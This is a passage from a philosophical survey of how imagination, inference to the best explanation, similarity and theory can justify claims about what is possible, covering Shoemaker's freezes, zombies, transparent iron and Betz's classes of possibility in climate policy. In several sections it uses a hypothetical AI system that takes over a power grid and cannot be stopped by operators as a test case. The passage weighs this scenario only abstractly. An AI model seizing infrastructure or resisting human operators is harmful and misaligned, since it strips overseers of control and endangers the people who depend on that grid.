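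In the final version, Traynor drops "we should conclude" and claims that if there is a possible world whose observable facts make it objectively reasonable to conclude that *p* is true there, then *p* is possible. A critic may object that this moves from what it is reasonable to believe to what is the case. Traynor answers that every inference to the best explanation does this. Thomson, for example, inferred that there were particles in his tube, not that physicists ought to believe there were.

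Traynor says that the principle is not a guarantee, although its final wording makes it look like one, because inference to the best explanation sometimes goes wrong. The principle is probably best read as a rule for forming beliefs, which people should follow if they also infer the best explanation of actual events.

The rule is deliberately limited to the conclusion that *p* is true at *some* world, rather than at the world imagined. Everything in Shoemaker's description could be true of a universe where the three regions really do skip a freeze at the same time. Infinitely many possible worlds fit the description, differing in details such as how many objects each region contains. If it were reasonable to conclude of each one that it has total freezes, it would seem reasonable to conclude that they all do, which is false if the description leaves the matter open. Similarly, a person may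 reasonably expect each lottery ticket to lose, but she should not conclude that all of them will.

On this view, a person can learn that something is possible by imagining a world in which it is false. She might imagine a machine that passes Turing's test, infer that machines could think, and be right, although the machine she imagined did not think. Traynor therefore does not have to claim that everything that passes the test thinks. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules, has persuaded many people that this claim is false.

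### Hanrahan's bear

Hanrahan (2007), in *Imagination and possibility*, had already used inference to the best explanation to justify possibility claims, though much more ordinary ones. As Traynor reports her example, she deliberately pictures a bear in her backyard. She has heard that someone recently saw a bear on a porch, and her neighbours keep their bird feeders full, which attracts bears. She then considers an "epistemic twin", Rebecca, a possible person who has had the same mental life as her up to this moment. The same image comes to Rebecca without her summoning it.

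Hanrahan argues that Rebecca may reasonably believe that she is seeing a bear if her experience meets three requirements:

1. "I am seeing a bear" explains the experience better than any rival account does, and it fits into Rebecca's wider picture of the world without making that picture worse in the long run.
2. The explanation includes or implies that her senses are working normally and show her how things are.
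3. The experience is sensory, and it is usually forceful, vivid and determinate.

The bird feeders and the recent sighting help meet the first two requirements, and a vivid enough image meets the third. Rebecca reasons as Hanrahan does, and there is no sign that she is drunk or looking at a hologram, so Hanrahan treats her as a reliable witness. If a reliable witness in a possible world believes there is a bear in the yard, it is reasonable to think there could be one.

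The method also helps to settle what an image depicts. In a companion paper, *Problems for a Modal Epistemology*, Hanrahan pictures a man mowing her lawn who could be her father or her uncle, since they look alike. Her father lives down the street and nags her about the lawn, while her uncle lives near Washington and has no interest in lawns. If the image came to her spontaneously, the best explanation would be that she was seeing her father, so she would be justified in taking it as an image of him.

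A critic can charge Hanrahan with arguing in a circle. She wants to show that something is possible, but she begins by assuming that the image could have come to Rebecca unbidden, which is itself a possibility claim. Hanrahan replies that people can justify one belief about possibility without giving up all the others, as long as they don't assume the one in question. Rebecca's unbidden image might be a daydream or an optical illusion, so assuming that she could have it does not assume that there could be a bear.

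Traynor agrees that the circle is harmless, but he thinks it makes the method useless. Someone who doubts that there could be a bear in the yard will also doubt that the image could have come unbidden, while someone who accepts the image can simply imagine the bear. His own argument has the same structure, since he assumes that the regional freezes are possible, but it reaches a conclusion that imagination cannot establish directly.

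The criticism seems fair. The porch sighting and the bird feeders make the bear a live possibility, and they would do so without Rebecca. The method also gives odd results. Because the soil is loose and deep, Hanrahan can justify the belief that her dog Seamus could dig out of his pen, but only if she imagines it while looking at the pen. The soil is just as loose if she imagines his escape while at a grocery shop, but the method then gives her no justification, because her twin in the shop would blame an overactive imagination. Hanrahan accepts that her method covers only variations on a person's immediate surroundings.

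### Explaining actual evidence instead

Biggs and Wilson (2019), in *Abduction versus conceiving in modal epistemology*, also rely on inference to the best explanation, but in their main example the facts to be explained are actual. They call this kind of inference the "ultimate arbiter" of disputes about possibility. In their view, conceiving may provisionally support a possibility claim, but people who disagree, or want to be as careful as they can, should follow the best explanation even if it conflicts with what they can conceive.

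Biggs and Wilson apply this view to zombies. Conscious experiences seem always to accompany certain physical states, and they seem to have physical effects. There also seems to be a gap in any physical explanation of experience, and zombies seem conceivable. Biggs and Wilson compare two theories of these facts. The physicalist theory identifies experiences with physical states, which makes zombies impossible. The other theory treats experiences as something extra that a law of nature attaches to physical states. That law might not have held, so on this theory zombies are possible. The physicalist theory posits fewer kinds of thing and more easily explains how experiences have effects. The other theory better accounts for the explanatory gap and for why zombies seem conceivable. Whether zombies are possible depends on which theory is better overall.

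This view improves on the exchange between defenders of zombies and anti-zombies because the two sides can discuss which theory is simpler, whereas neither could inspect what the other imagined. Conceivability becomes one piece of evidence among several. But there is no agreed way to weigh a gain in simplicity against a loss elsewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers do not understand any of these standards particularly well. The two sides could easily end up disagreeing just as stubbornly about how to weigh the standards.

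Biggs and Wilson see a further advantage when it is unclear what a word applies to. They adapt Mark Wilson's example of a tribe that has never seen an aeroplane. Its members will call aeroplanes birds if they first see one flying, and houses if they first see one on the ground. Suppose that one member imagines an aeroplane in the air and concludes that birds could be made of metal, while another imagines it on the ground and insists that it is a house. They can ask which way of using these words makes for simpler and more fruitful theories, rather than consult their own reactions, which depend on which picture came first. Chemists took this approach when they decided to count hydrochloric acid as an acid. *Abductive two-dimensionalism* (Biggs and Wilson 2017) develops the approach into an account of how people know what their words apply to in merely possible cases.

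The same difficulty affects Turing's test. Two people may agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether to call it thinking. If so, the best explanation of its performance will not settle their dispute until they agree on how to use the word "thinking".

### Denying the imagined event

According to the philosopher James Robert Brown, whom Traynor quotes, George Berkeley and Ernst Mach denied that there would be any tension in Newton's cord. They thought that in an otherwise empty universe, the cord would be slack or the spheres would move together. They did not dispute that absolute space would best explain the tension if there were any.

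Traynor accepts that this stops the argument, because his principle applies only to a world that both sides regard as possible. He adds that if Berkeley and Mach had offered a rival explanation of the tension, they would have tacitly accepted his method. That is true, but they did not offer one, and it is hard to see how Newton could have persuaded them. Newton could not stipulate the tension, since they disputed that it would occur, and nobody can empty the universe to check.

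Shoemaker's freezes are open to a similar reply. Corish (2009), in *Could Time be Change?*, objects that Shoemaker begs the question by assuming that time flows equally in a frozen region and in a changing one. We could assume instead that no time flows where nothing changes, though it may flow elsewhere. On that assumption, when region A freezes, a year passes outside A but not within it, and when all three regions freeze, no time passes anywhere. The patterns the inhabitants observed would then give them no reason to believe in a changeless year.

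Warmbrod, in *Time, change and time without change*, also thinks that Shoemaker's argument fails as it stands, because it conflicts with a plausible account of how people measure time. He argues that the same account supports a revised version that does reach Shoemaker's conclusion. With this method, philosophers can at least argue about something more definite than whether they can imagine a changeless year. The dispute continues, though, and people who disagree about the explanation may also disagree about the event.

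### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen worries that people compare only the explanations that have occurred to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this worry can be overcome only if the best explanation on the list is usually also better than all those that nobody thought of. Van Fraassen finds it implausible that people are that good at listing the right candidates.

With actual events, people can reduce the risk of accepting a wrong explanation by collecting more evidence. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not following the orbit that astronomers had predicted from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it, and astronomers soon found Neptune. If the planet had not been there, they would have had to look for another explanation. Shoemaker's universe is imagined, so nobody can make observations to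 test an explanation of what happens in it.

The shortage of facts is a bigger problem than it may seem, because one additional fact can overturn an explanation. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tim and Harry have ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then someone sees them jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. But that may not be the best explanation if they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. In real life, there is a fact about whether they were partners, and someone can find it out, but in a story they were partners only if the author says so. The author of an imagined event can therefore make almost any explanation the best one by deciding what to leave out.

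Traynor excludes bad lots by definition, since a conclusion drawn from one does not count as objectively reasonable. This protects the principle but gives people no way to tell whether their own list of explanations is a bad lot.

A more basic puzzle is why being the *best* explanation should matter for possibility. Explanations of an actual event compete because at most one of them is true, but usually several can be possible. The snow tracks could have come from a person on snowshoes, a trained monkey or an artist. The person is by far the best explanation, but the monkey is just as possible. The ranking does matter when at most one candidate is possible, as with Biggs's three accounts of water. But then the top-ranked candidate needs to be the right one, and the worry about bad lots still applies in full.

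### Misleading evidence for something impossible

Imagined evidence can also support a claim that could not have been true. Hanrahan discusses a television report that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. In the report, astronomers have discovered a body that appears about once every thousand years. It last appeared in antiquity, close to where people around the Mediterranean would have seen Venus, and the astronomers conclude that it was the real Hesperus. People reasonably learn a good deal from the news, so her twin would apparently be justified in believing something impossible.

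Hanrahan replies that her twin knows what she knows. If they both use the two names for Venus, and know that they do, the twin should conclude only that people once used "Hesperus" for something else. If they use the names more loosely, the report may be true, but it describes nothing impossible. This deals with the example because astronomers have already discovered the fact that rules out the wrong conclusion. Traynor similarly warns against imagining a world where we know less than we actually do.

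Neither reply helps when nobody yet knows the relevant fact. Suppose that time necessarily involves change, although no philosopher has proved it. The regional freezes could still occur, if we set Corish's objection aside. The inhabitants could keep perfect records for ten thousand years, and the simplest explanation of those records would still be a total freeze every sixtieth year. It would be reasonable for them to believe that explanation even though it would be impossible.

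Traynor can appeal to his condition that a conclusion is objectively reasonable only if it takes account of all relevant facts. If "all relevant facts" includes the fact that time involves change, the inhabitants' conclusion was never objectively reasonable, and the case is not a counterexample to the principle. But then nobody can know that the principle applies to Shoemaker's universe without first knowing whether time involves change, which is what the thought experiment was meant to help decide. If the phrase covers only facts that someone could observe, people can apply the principle, but in this case it leads them to a false conclusion.

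Biggs and Wilson face a related objection about a world full of entities that nobody could detect. People who preferred simpler theories there would go wrong, because the simplest theory of what they observed would leave these entities out. Biggs and Wilson reply that every good form of inference needs enough relevant evidence. They compare *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", which can also yield falsehoods if the premises are false. The comparison is imperfect, because *modus ponens* never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and inference to the best explanation sometimes does. Their stronger reply is that the inhabitants could not possibly tell that they lived in such a world, so its mere possibility does not make it unreasonable for them, or for us, to prefer simpler theories.

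If Traynor takes the same line, he can say that Shoemaker's universe gives people *some* warrant for thinking that time could pass without change, while admitting that they may be mistaken. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much warrant they have. People have some reason to trust inference to the best explanation about actual events because they could check its results, as they did with Neptune. Nobody has checked whether the best explanation of an imagined event was possible except by finding an actual case or by reasoning in some other way.

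### A probability argument

The following derivation is not Traynor's and comes from none of the works above. It uses only standard probability theory. Let *E* be the imagined evidence and *p* the hypothesis that would explain it, and let the probabilities be a person's degrees of confidence about the actual world. Suppose that she thinks *E* might occur, so that P(*E*) is above zero. Suppose also that if *E* did occur she would give *p* some credence, so that P(*p* given *E*) is above zero. Then

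P(*p*) ≥ P(*p* and *E*) = P(*E*) × P(*p* given *E*) > 0.

The inequality holds because *p* is true whenever *p* and *E* are both true. So *p* already had a probability above zero, and was therefore open for her, before she thought about how to explain *E*. The exercise may have drawn her attention to this.

Finding the best explanation of an imagined event may show only that the explanation is epistemically possible. For example, an ancient stargazer thinks that Hesperus and Phosphorus may be two different bodies. Let *E* be the event that someone sees two equally bright planets at once, one where the evening star usually appears and the other where the morning star does. If he gives *E* a probability of 0.1, and would be 90 per cent confident that there are two bodies if it happened, then he must already give the two-body hypothesis a probability of at least 0.09. There is nothing wrong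 with his reasoning, but Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so they could not have been two bodies.

We could instead interpret the probabilities so that only metaphysically possible things can have a probability above zero. The derivation would then establish a metaphysical possibility. But to give *p* a positive probability on the evidence *E*, the person would first have to know that *p* is metaphysically possible, so her reasoning would be circular in the way Traynor tried to avoid when he reinterpreted Lipton.

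The derivation applies to events that might actually happen, such as a machine passing Turing's test or an AI system taking over a power grid. But our universe does not consist of two spheres or of three regions that freeze in turn, so P(*E*) is zero for those cases, and Traynor has to rely on his principle alone.

The exercise is still useful for such events. Someone might give thinking machines a probability of exactly zero but admit that a machine might one day talk like a person for years. She is then committed to saying that even this would not raise her confidence above zero. If she is unwilling to say so, she has learned that she was never certain that machines could not think.

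## The view that imagination cannot support claims far from experience

Zombies, a universe of two spheres and a year without change are all far from anything people have experienced. Peter van Inwagen thinks that imagining such things cannot show whether they are possible. He defended this view, which philosophers now call moderate modal scepticism, in *Modal Epistemology* (1998). On this view, people know a great many everyday possibilities but cannot reliably judge what is possible in cases far from ordinary experience.

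Van Inwagen compares judging what is possible to judging distance by eye. People can tell by looking roughly how far away a house or a tree is. As *The Limits of Modal Knowledge* (Visser 2019) retells the comparison, many people in the past judged the sun and the moon in the same way and took them to be about as far off as the most distant things on the horizon. Looking harder would not have helped, and they could not tell from the experience that their eyes were no longer reliable. Van Inwagen suspects that philosophers make a similar mistake. They judge correctly that a table could have stood two feet to the left, and then trust the same sense of possibility when they think about disembodied souls.

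### What van Inwagen accepts and what he doubts

Van Inwagen is a sceptic, but he still thinks people can know or reasonably believe many things. Those listed in *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* include everyday possibilities, the truths of logic and mathematics, simple impossibilities, such as a wine bottle that is itself liquid, and the possibility of whatever actually exists. People can also combine such knowledge with facts about how the world is put together, as in Kripke's argument about gold.

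Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, collect the claims he doubts. Some have served as premises in arguments about God or the soul, for example that there could be a perfect being, or that van Inwagen could exist although nothing material did. Others have nothing to do with religion. They include a pure colour besides red, yellow, green and blue, different laws of physics, and a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light. He does not say that any of these is impossible. He says that people cannot know either way by their own powers. (He makes an exception for divine revelation, and believes that he does know some of the claims on the list.)

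Van Inwagen argues that we cannot infer that transparent iron is possible just because its description contains no contradiction. A contradiction shows that something is impossible, but there may be impossible things whose descriptions contain none. He compares this to a map on which someone has marked certain islands "uninhabitable" without claiming to have marked them all. A traveller can trust the marks, but she would be foolish to conclude that people could live on every unmarked island.

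He also points out that arguments from remote possibilities tend to end in stalemate. A dualist may claim that he could exist without anything material existing, add that immaterial things are immaterial by nature, and conclude that he is not a material thing. A materialist can claim that he could exist without anything immaterial existing and reach the opposite conclusion by the same steps. Defenders of zombies and anti-zombies are in the same stalemate.

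### Transparent iron

On Yablo's criterion, a person who wants to show that transparent iron is possible has to imagine a world that she takes to verify the claim. Van Inwagen suggests that she might imagine a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize, thanks the people who supported his long search for transparent iron, and holds up something that looks like a lump of glass while the crowd cheers.

Van Inwagen grants that the person imagining the scene has imagined a world, but denies that it is a world with transparent iron in it. The scene leaves open whether there is any, since the scientist might be holding glass as part of a hoax or a parody of the ceremony. The person imagining it can stipulate that the lump is iron, but Kung would say that "iron" is then only a label.

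To do better, she would have to start from why iron is opaque. Iron is a metal, so some of its electrons move freely through the solid, and they respond to light of every visible colour. Even a sheet of ordinary iron much thinner than a hair blocks visible light. She would need to describe an arrangement of iron atoms that holds together as a solid, work out how the electrons would behave in it, and show that visible light would pass through three inches of it. The material would also have to remain iron, so a glass containing iron would not count. Van Inwagen compares the detail required to what physicists imagine when they try to explain superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry a current without resistance.

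Since the claim concerns metaphysical possibility, she need not keep to the actual laws of physics. The Finnish article *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa* quotes a passage in which van Inwagen concedes that she could perhaps let Planck's constant vary. But she would then also have to find out whether there could still be iron if the constant were different.

Few philosophers try to imagine scenarios in this much detail, yet many are confident about such claims. Van Inwagen attributes this confidence to their social surroundings, saying that the philosopher Richard Gale's judgements about remote possibilities come from "what his peers will let him get away with saying". That may well be true, but a belief with a bad origin can still be correct, so the case for scepticism has to rest on the lack of detail in what philosophers imagine.

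### Hawke's safe materials

In *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, Hawke (2011) defended this scepticism and developed it into a positive account, the "safe explanation" theory. On this theory, a scenario can support a possibility claim if its author builds it only from materials whose possibility nobody in the debate disputes. Hawke (2016) states this as a principle in *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?*. A person may reasonably believe that something is possible if she knows a story from which it follows and reasonably believes that every sentence of the story either belongs to a "modally safe base" or follows from that base. A base is safe if its sentences could uncontroversially all be true together.

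Hawke's own example is an empty mug that could have had coffee in it. He can tell a story in which he goes to the kitchen and makes some. But the story has to be about *his* mug, and he does not know its essential properties, so even this might seem too controversial for a safe base. He thinks experience solves the problem. He can draw on what has actually happened, and on the rule that if one object could have a certain property, then so could another that seems relevantly similar. He can also infer that something is possible if its possibility is part of the best explanation of an established fact. He can then use a possibility established in any of these ways in the base of the next story.

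A story usually needs several safe materials, and it may not be safe to combine them. One of several rules Hawke considers for combining them is that if an object could exist, and some property could occur, then the object could have that property. A moderate sceptic can hardly accept this rule, because iron exists and some things are transparent, so transparent iron would be possible in one step. A more modest rule allows a person to combine only states of affairs that exist independently of each other. But then she has to know that they are independent, and she does not know whether being iron is compatible with being transparent.

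The AI scenario raises the same problem. Even if a reader can support its other parts one by one, whether anybody can stop the system depends on how the grid works and what its operators can do by hand. She therefore cannot treat the failure to stop it as an independent part and add it to the rest.

Dohrn, in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, objects that Hawke's method cannot establish anything controversial, because a base that entails a disputed claim must, as a whole, be at least as controversial as that claim, and people will notice this once they see the entailment. This objection seems hasty, since the same could be said of any valid argument, yet mathematicians often accept a surprising theorem because it follows from axioms they already trusted. Hawke's method could work the same way if people have reasons to accept the whole base that do not depend on their view of the conclusion.

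Another part of Hawke's work is more worrying for anyone interested in new technology. He uses his scepticism to defend expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone who has seen many emeralds, all of them green, has reason to believe that green emeralds are possible. On Hawke's view, she has no reason to believe that yellow ones are, since being able to imagine one is not enough. He then adds the principle that a person may believe something is true if she has reason to believe it is possible and no reason to believe its opposite is possible. So someone who has seen only green emeralds may believe that the next one will be green.

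Someone who knows almost nothing about a new machine has no warrant for believing that it could cause a blackout, and she can easily see that it might not. By Hawke's principle, she may believe that it will not cause one. If she learns how the machine works, she might lose this entitlement. It is odd that knowing less should entitle her to the belief, so a moderate sceptic does better to leave the principle out and say only that she does not know whether the machine could cause a blackout.

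### Whether the demand for detail rules out too much

Heimir Geirsson replied to van Inwagen that nobody could meet his standard even for everyday claims. Van Inwagen accepts that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, but imagining this in full would require settling how American history would have gone, whether Jackie might still have married Onassis, and what the wedding would have been like. Dohrn adds that nobody can specify the molecular structure of a region in which the table stands two feet to the left. If missing detail keeps people from knowing what is possible for iron, it seems to keep them from knowing what is possible for tables too.

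Geirsson concludes that the standard is too demanding and that imagining something always gives some reason to think it possible. Dohrn rejects this, because people can imagine both a proof and a refutation of Goldbach's conjecture. He also reports that his reactions to the examples vary. He is certain about the table and would dismiss a question about Onassis as beside the point. He is mildly puzzled about how a record player completely free of background noise, another of Geirsson's examples, would work. He is uncertain about a naturally purple cow when he considers van Inwagen's question of whether there is a purple pigment that cow DNA could produce and place in the coat.

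These reactions seem right, and Dohrn has a plausible explanation of them. A person imagining a scenario may leave out a detail if she can assume that it would be much as it is in some actual case. People have moved many tables, and their molecules have never prevented it. Most of Kennedy's contemporaries died of natural causes. The best precedent Dohrn finds for the purple cow is the mandrill, a primate whose skin has bright colours from red to blue. If such colours could evolve in one mammal, perhaps purple could evolve in another. He thinks the mandrill should make people slightly more confident that a purple cow is possible, but it doesn't settle the question.

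Visser draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. He finds no principled line between tables and transparent iron, so he denies that people know the table could have been elsewhere. For it to be elsewhere now, somebody would have had to move it, that person would have had to be in other places beforehand, and so on back through a different history of the cosmos. *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021) mentions a common, related complaint that van Inwagen gives too little reason for a presumption against remote claims. It adds that critics tend to overlook one of his sources, a 1972 article by John Seddon.

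Van Inwagen admits that he cannot explain how people know that the table could have been two feet to the left. This does not refute his view, because people judged the distance to a tree by eye long before anyone understood how they did it, and they could walk to the tree to check. Similarly, someone who doubts her judgement about the table can push it two feet to the left. This shows that her sense of where tables can go is generally sound, although it does not prove that the table could have been there a minute ago, which is what Visser disputes. Nobody has a record of such successes with perfect beings or new colours. That seems a good enough reason to treat those cases differently, even if there is no sharp line.

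Dohrn also tries to use the comparison with eyesight against the sceptic. He says that nobody would claim to judge the size of the sun just by looking, because people sense when something is out of range of their eyes. Likewise, he argues, their confidence about possibilities should be a fair sign that they are in a position to judge. But according to van Inwagen, people did make confident judgements about the sun and the moon, and they were wrong. They stopped trusting their eyes after astronomers had worked out the distances by other means, and nobody has yet found another way to check whether disembodied souls are possible.

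### The premise taken from Yablo

Van Inwagen's argument, as Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri set it out, has two premises. The first, which he takes from Yablo, is that the only ways to learn that a false claim could have been true are to be told so or to imagine, in enough detail, a world where it is true. The second is that people cannot imagine such a world in enough detail when the claim is remote. Most replies concern the second premise or the amount of detail required, but Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri attack the first premise.

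The first premise is appealing because possibility is usually treated formally in terms of possible worlds. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri doubt that there are any worlds complete enough to settle every question. They compare possibility with time. Every stretch of time may divide into shorter stretches, so that there are no instants without duration. People can know that it rained yesterday without knowing whether such instants exist, and knowing that a cup could break may similarly not require complete worlds.

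Even if there are complete worlds, people may not learn about possibilities through them. The definition of a possible world already uses the word "could", so it would be more natural to understand possibility first and worlds afterwards. This is a good objection to the argument as van Inwagen gave it. However, he never firmly committed himself to Yablo's account, and thought only that it contained enough truth to support his scepticism.

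Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri therefore ask whether the scepticism could rest on something else. They consider Timothy Williamson's account, which explains knowledge of possibility through ordinary "what if" reasoning. On his account, a person supposes that something is the case and works out what else would then be true. If a thorough search leads to no contradiction, she may conclude that what she supposed is possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri examine three ways of arguing from this account to van Inwagen's conclusion.

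One argument for this view is that humans evolved to answer "what if" questions about their surroundings, and so cannot be trusted to answer remote ones. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reply that this would also discredit arithmetic, since our ancestors did not need to know about large prime numbers. Another argument is that someone who imagines a remote scenario and finds no contradiction may have missed one. But the same is true of someone who imagines Kennedy dying a natural death, and van Inwagen does not want to be sceptical about that possibility.

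They have more sympathy for the argument that the search gets harder the further the supposition is from the actual world. If you suppose that you drank one more cup of coffee today, you can keep the laws of nature, the national borders and the walls of the building as they are. If you suppose a universe containing only two metal spheres, you can still work out a lot about it, because you can keep the laws. If you suppose a universe where every part of matter can be divided into further parts, it is hard to say even which laws to keep.

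They conclude that remote possibilities are hard to know, but not that nobody can know them. They recommend equal humility about what is possible and about what people could find out. They also point out that van Inwagen measured distance in the wrong way. Physicists know that many states of affairs described in physics textbooks are possible, though these have never occurred and have nothing to do with daily life. The relevant distance is from the actual world, including the parts of it that only specialists know, so a strange new machine may be closer than it seems to people who know little about machines.

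### Likeness to things that have happened

If distance from the actual world is what matters, knowledge of the actual world should be the best guide to possibility. Sonia Roca-Royes (2017), whose account Dohrn summarises, infers what is possible for one thing from what is true of a similar thing. John is human and bald, and Jack is human, so Jack could be bald too. In general, if *a* has features *F* and *G*, and *b* has *F*, then *b* could also have *G*. This works because nature is uniform and laws connect a thing's make-up with what it does. The fewer things a person has come across with both *F* and *G*, the more specific the shared feature *F* has to be.

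This account requires no imagining, so it avoids the worry that people find in a scenario only what they put there. However, it depends on which similarities count. John Maynard Keynes asked whether a book bound in red morocco leather is more similar to one in blue morocco or one in red calf. The answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. Schoonen (2020), in *Tales of Similarity and Imagination*, proposes an account of this type and discusses how relevant similarity relates to causal knowledge and to the kinds that things belong to.

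Transparent iron illustrates why causes matter. In 2009 Yanming Ma and colleagues reported that sodium, also a metal, becomes transparent at about two million times atmospheric pressure. The pressure forces sodium's electrons into the gaps between its atoms, which makes it an insulator. The iron at the centre of the Earth is under even greater pressure and is still a metal. So although one might use Roca-Royes's pattern to conclude that iron could become transparent too, being a metal under high pressure is not a close enough similarity to support that conclusion. Recognising this requires knowing why sodium changes.

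Technology that does not exist raises a further difficulty, because Roca-Royes's pattern applies to an existing *b*, and nobody can examine a machine that has not been built. Dohrn thinks this restriction is too narrow and would let people reason by likeness about imagined things. For the noiseless record player, he points to existing techniques for isolating and smoothing out unwanted sound, and imagines an advanced version of them in a soundproof bubble around the player. Precedents for each part still leave open whether the parts would work together, since the whole device has no precedent.

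Someone might try to reason from familiar devices to the new one in small steps, each barely different from the last. Dohrn says that confidence in such reasoning should fall as the steps move farther from known cases. In some cases, the reasoning fails altogether. Suppose a builder makes a series of stone pillars, each slightly larger than the one before but with the same proportions. Doubling every dimension makes a pillar eight times as heavy but its base only four times as large, so each square centimetre of the base carries twice the load. At some size the stone will crush under its own weight, even though that pillar is almost identical to the previous one, which stood. The builder could not have learned this by comparing neighbouring pillars and needed a theory of how weight and strength change with size.

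### Theories that imply a possibility

In *Modal Justification via Theories* (2017), Bob Fischer argues that justification for all but ordinary possibility claims comes from theories. On his view, a person is justified in believing such a claim if she justifiably believes a theory on which it is true, believes the claim on the basis of that theory, and has no undermining evidence. She does not have to picture anything, and the theory may apply to cases unlike any she has seen.

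Spaceflight is a good example. In 1903, more than fifty years before the first satellite, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a formula for the speed a rocket can reach. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the speed gained is

*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass of the rocket with its fuel, and *m*₁ the mass once the fuel has gone. A satellite in low orbit needs about 8 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, the fuelled rocket has to weigh about 7.4 times as much as the empty one. Anyone who accepted Newton's mechanics, from which the formula follows, had good reason to think that reaching orbit was physically possible. The formula did not show that anyone could build an engine that powerful or a tank that light, so the practical claim remained open, but it told engineers what they would have to achieve.

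For a technology that does not exist, Fischer's account therefore requires an accepted theory that covers the device and implies that it could do what people claim. This condition is demanding, and it may leave a question undecided where there are only rival theories, as with zombies. Fischer accepts that his view is cautious and probably leaves some of the claims that interest philosophers unjustified.

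Similarity to known cases supports only part of the AI scenario. In December 2015 hackers broke into the control systems of power companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. This is a close precedent for the claim that an intruder acting through computers could black out a region. However, staff restored the power within hours by operating switches by hand, so the precedent does not support the claim that nobody could stop the intruder. A defender of the scenario may answer that an AI system could be far more capable than those hackers. But this answer relies on a difference from the known case, so she would need a well-supported theory of how greater capability would defeat people who can work the switches themselves.

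## The view that imagined outcomes should be sorted by what is known about them

A moderate sceptic can say that she does not know whether an AI system could defeat grid operators who work the switches by hand. A government that has to protect the grid needs more guidance than this, because doing nothing is also a decision. Some philosophers who study climate change and new technologies have therefore asked how people should treat outcomes that nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible.

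The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Hopster notes that scholars disagree about much of this principle but seem to agree that it applies only to threats that are realistic possibilities, not far-fetched fantasies. They therefore have to explain what makes a possibility realistic.

### Betz's classes of possibility

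For the philosopher Gregor Betz, something is a serious possibility if it is logically consistent with everything people know. Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, treats this as an account of epistemic possibility, though it is stricter than the everyday "for all we know". A forecast that conflicts with known facts is not a serious possibility in Betz's sense, even if nobody has noticed the conflict and so nobody can say that the forecast is false. Betz accepts that where people know very little, almost anything counts as a serious possibility, because there is little for it to conflict with.

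People often cannot tell whether an outcome is consistent with everything they know, so Betz sorts outcomes by what people have shown about them. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016), he calls an outcome "verified" if someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, and "falsified" if someone has shown that it is not. An outcome is merely articulated if someone has described it but nobody has verified or falsified it.

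| Class | What people have shown | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | The outcome is consistent with what they know | The sea keeps rising at its present rate until 2100 |
| Falsified | The outcome conflicts with what they know | Melting ice raises the sea by 100 metres, although all the ice on land would raise it by only about 70 |
| Merely articulated | Neither | Collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100 |

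The word "verified" is a little misleading, since a verified outcome may never happen. The table also has no row for outcomes that nobody has thought of. Betz discusses such outcomes in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016). His example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallows the Earth. The collider's safety group argued that no consistent physical theory allows such black holes to be stable and to absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but points out that physicists may not have thought of every theory. The group had a better argument, which does not depend on a complete list of theories. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

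### Which possibilities should guide policy

Betz's classes raise the question of which outcomes a government should plan for. He first described two answers, which the climate scientist Judith Curry (2010) summarises. Under "modal inductivism", people should count an outcome as possible only if they can infer from what they know that it is possible. Under "modal falsificationism", they may also invent outcomes freely, and should count as possible any that do not conflict with what they know.

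Inductivism may lead people to overlook real dangers. Betz's example is the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC based its range of future sea levels entirely on computer models that left out an important cause of rising seas, the melting of the polar ice sheets. It did not report higher levels as possibilities, although nobody had shown that they were impossible. It later added upper limits that were not based only on models.

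Falsificationism avoids this mistake, but it can leave a government with an enormous range of outcomes. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (Betz 2009), Betz acknowledged that climate scientists following this method could find no robust upper limit on future warming. He saw this as a reason to cut emissions even more drastically than people were proposing, not as an objection to the method. The argument seems one-sided, because an opponent of drastic cuts could use the same method and point out that nobody has refuted every story in which the cuts ruin an economy and lead to war.

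Betz soon looked for a position between the two. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009) and *What's the worst case?* (2010), he proposed that scientists should report which kind of possibility each outcome is, rather than only whether it is possible. By 2015 he had concluded that it was a mistake to ask which class of outcome should guide policy, because verified, falsified and merely articulated outcomes are all relevant to decisions.

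This is more sensible than either of the earlier answers, but a government must still decide how much weight to give each class. Suppose a city always chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst verified sea-level rise is one metre and the worst that nobody has refuted is two, the city may choose a different sea wall depending on which figure it uses. Betz recognised in 2010 that his scheme cast doubt on whether the standard rules for rational decisions still applied.

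### Katzav's alternative

It is also unclear how to verify a possibility. Betz argues that a model's result shows an outcome to be possible only if the model, its settings and its starting conditions are together consistent with what people know. Climate models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, so Betz doubts that their results verify any possibilities. By this standard, the IPCC had not verified even the sea levels it did report in 2001. A false assumption does no harm if it doesn't affect the result, but Betz worked through an argument of this kind for regional rainfall and found it complicated and doubtful.

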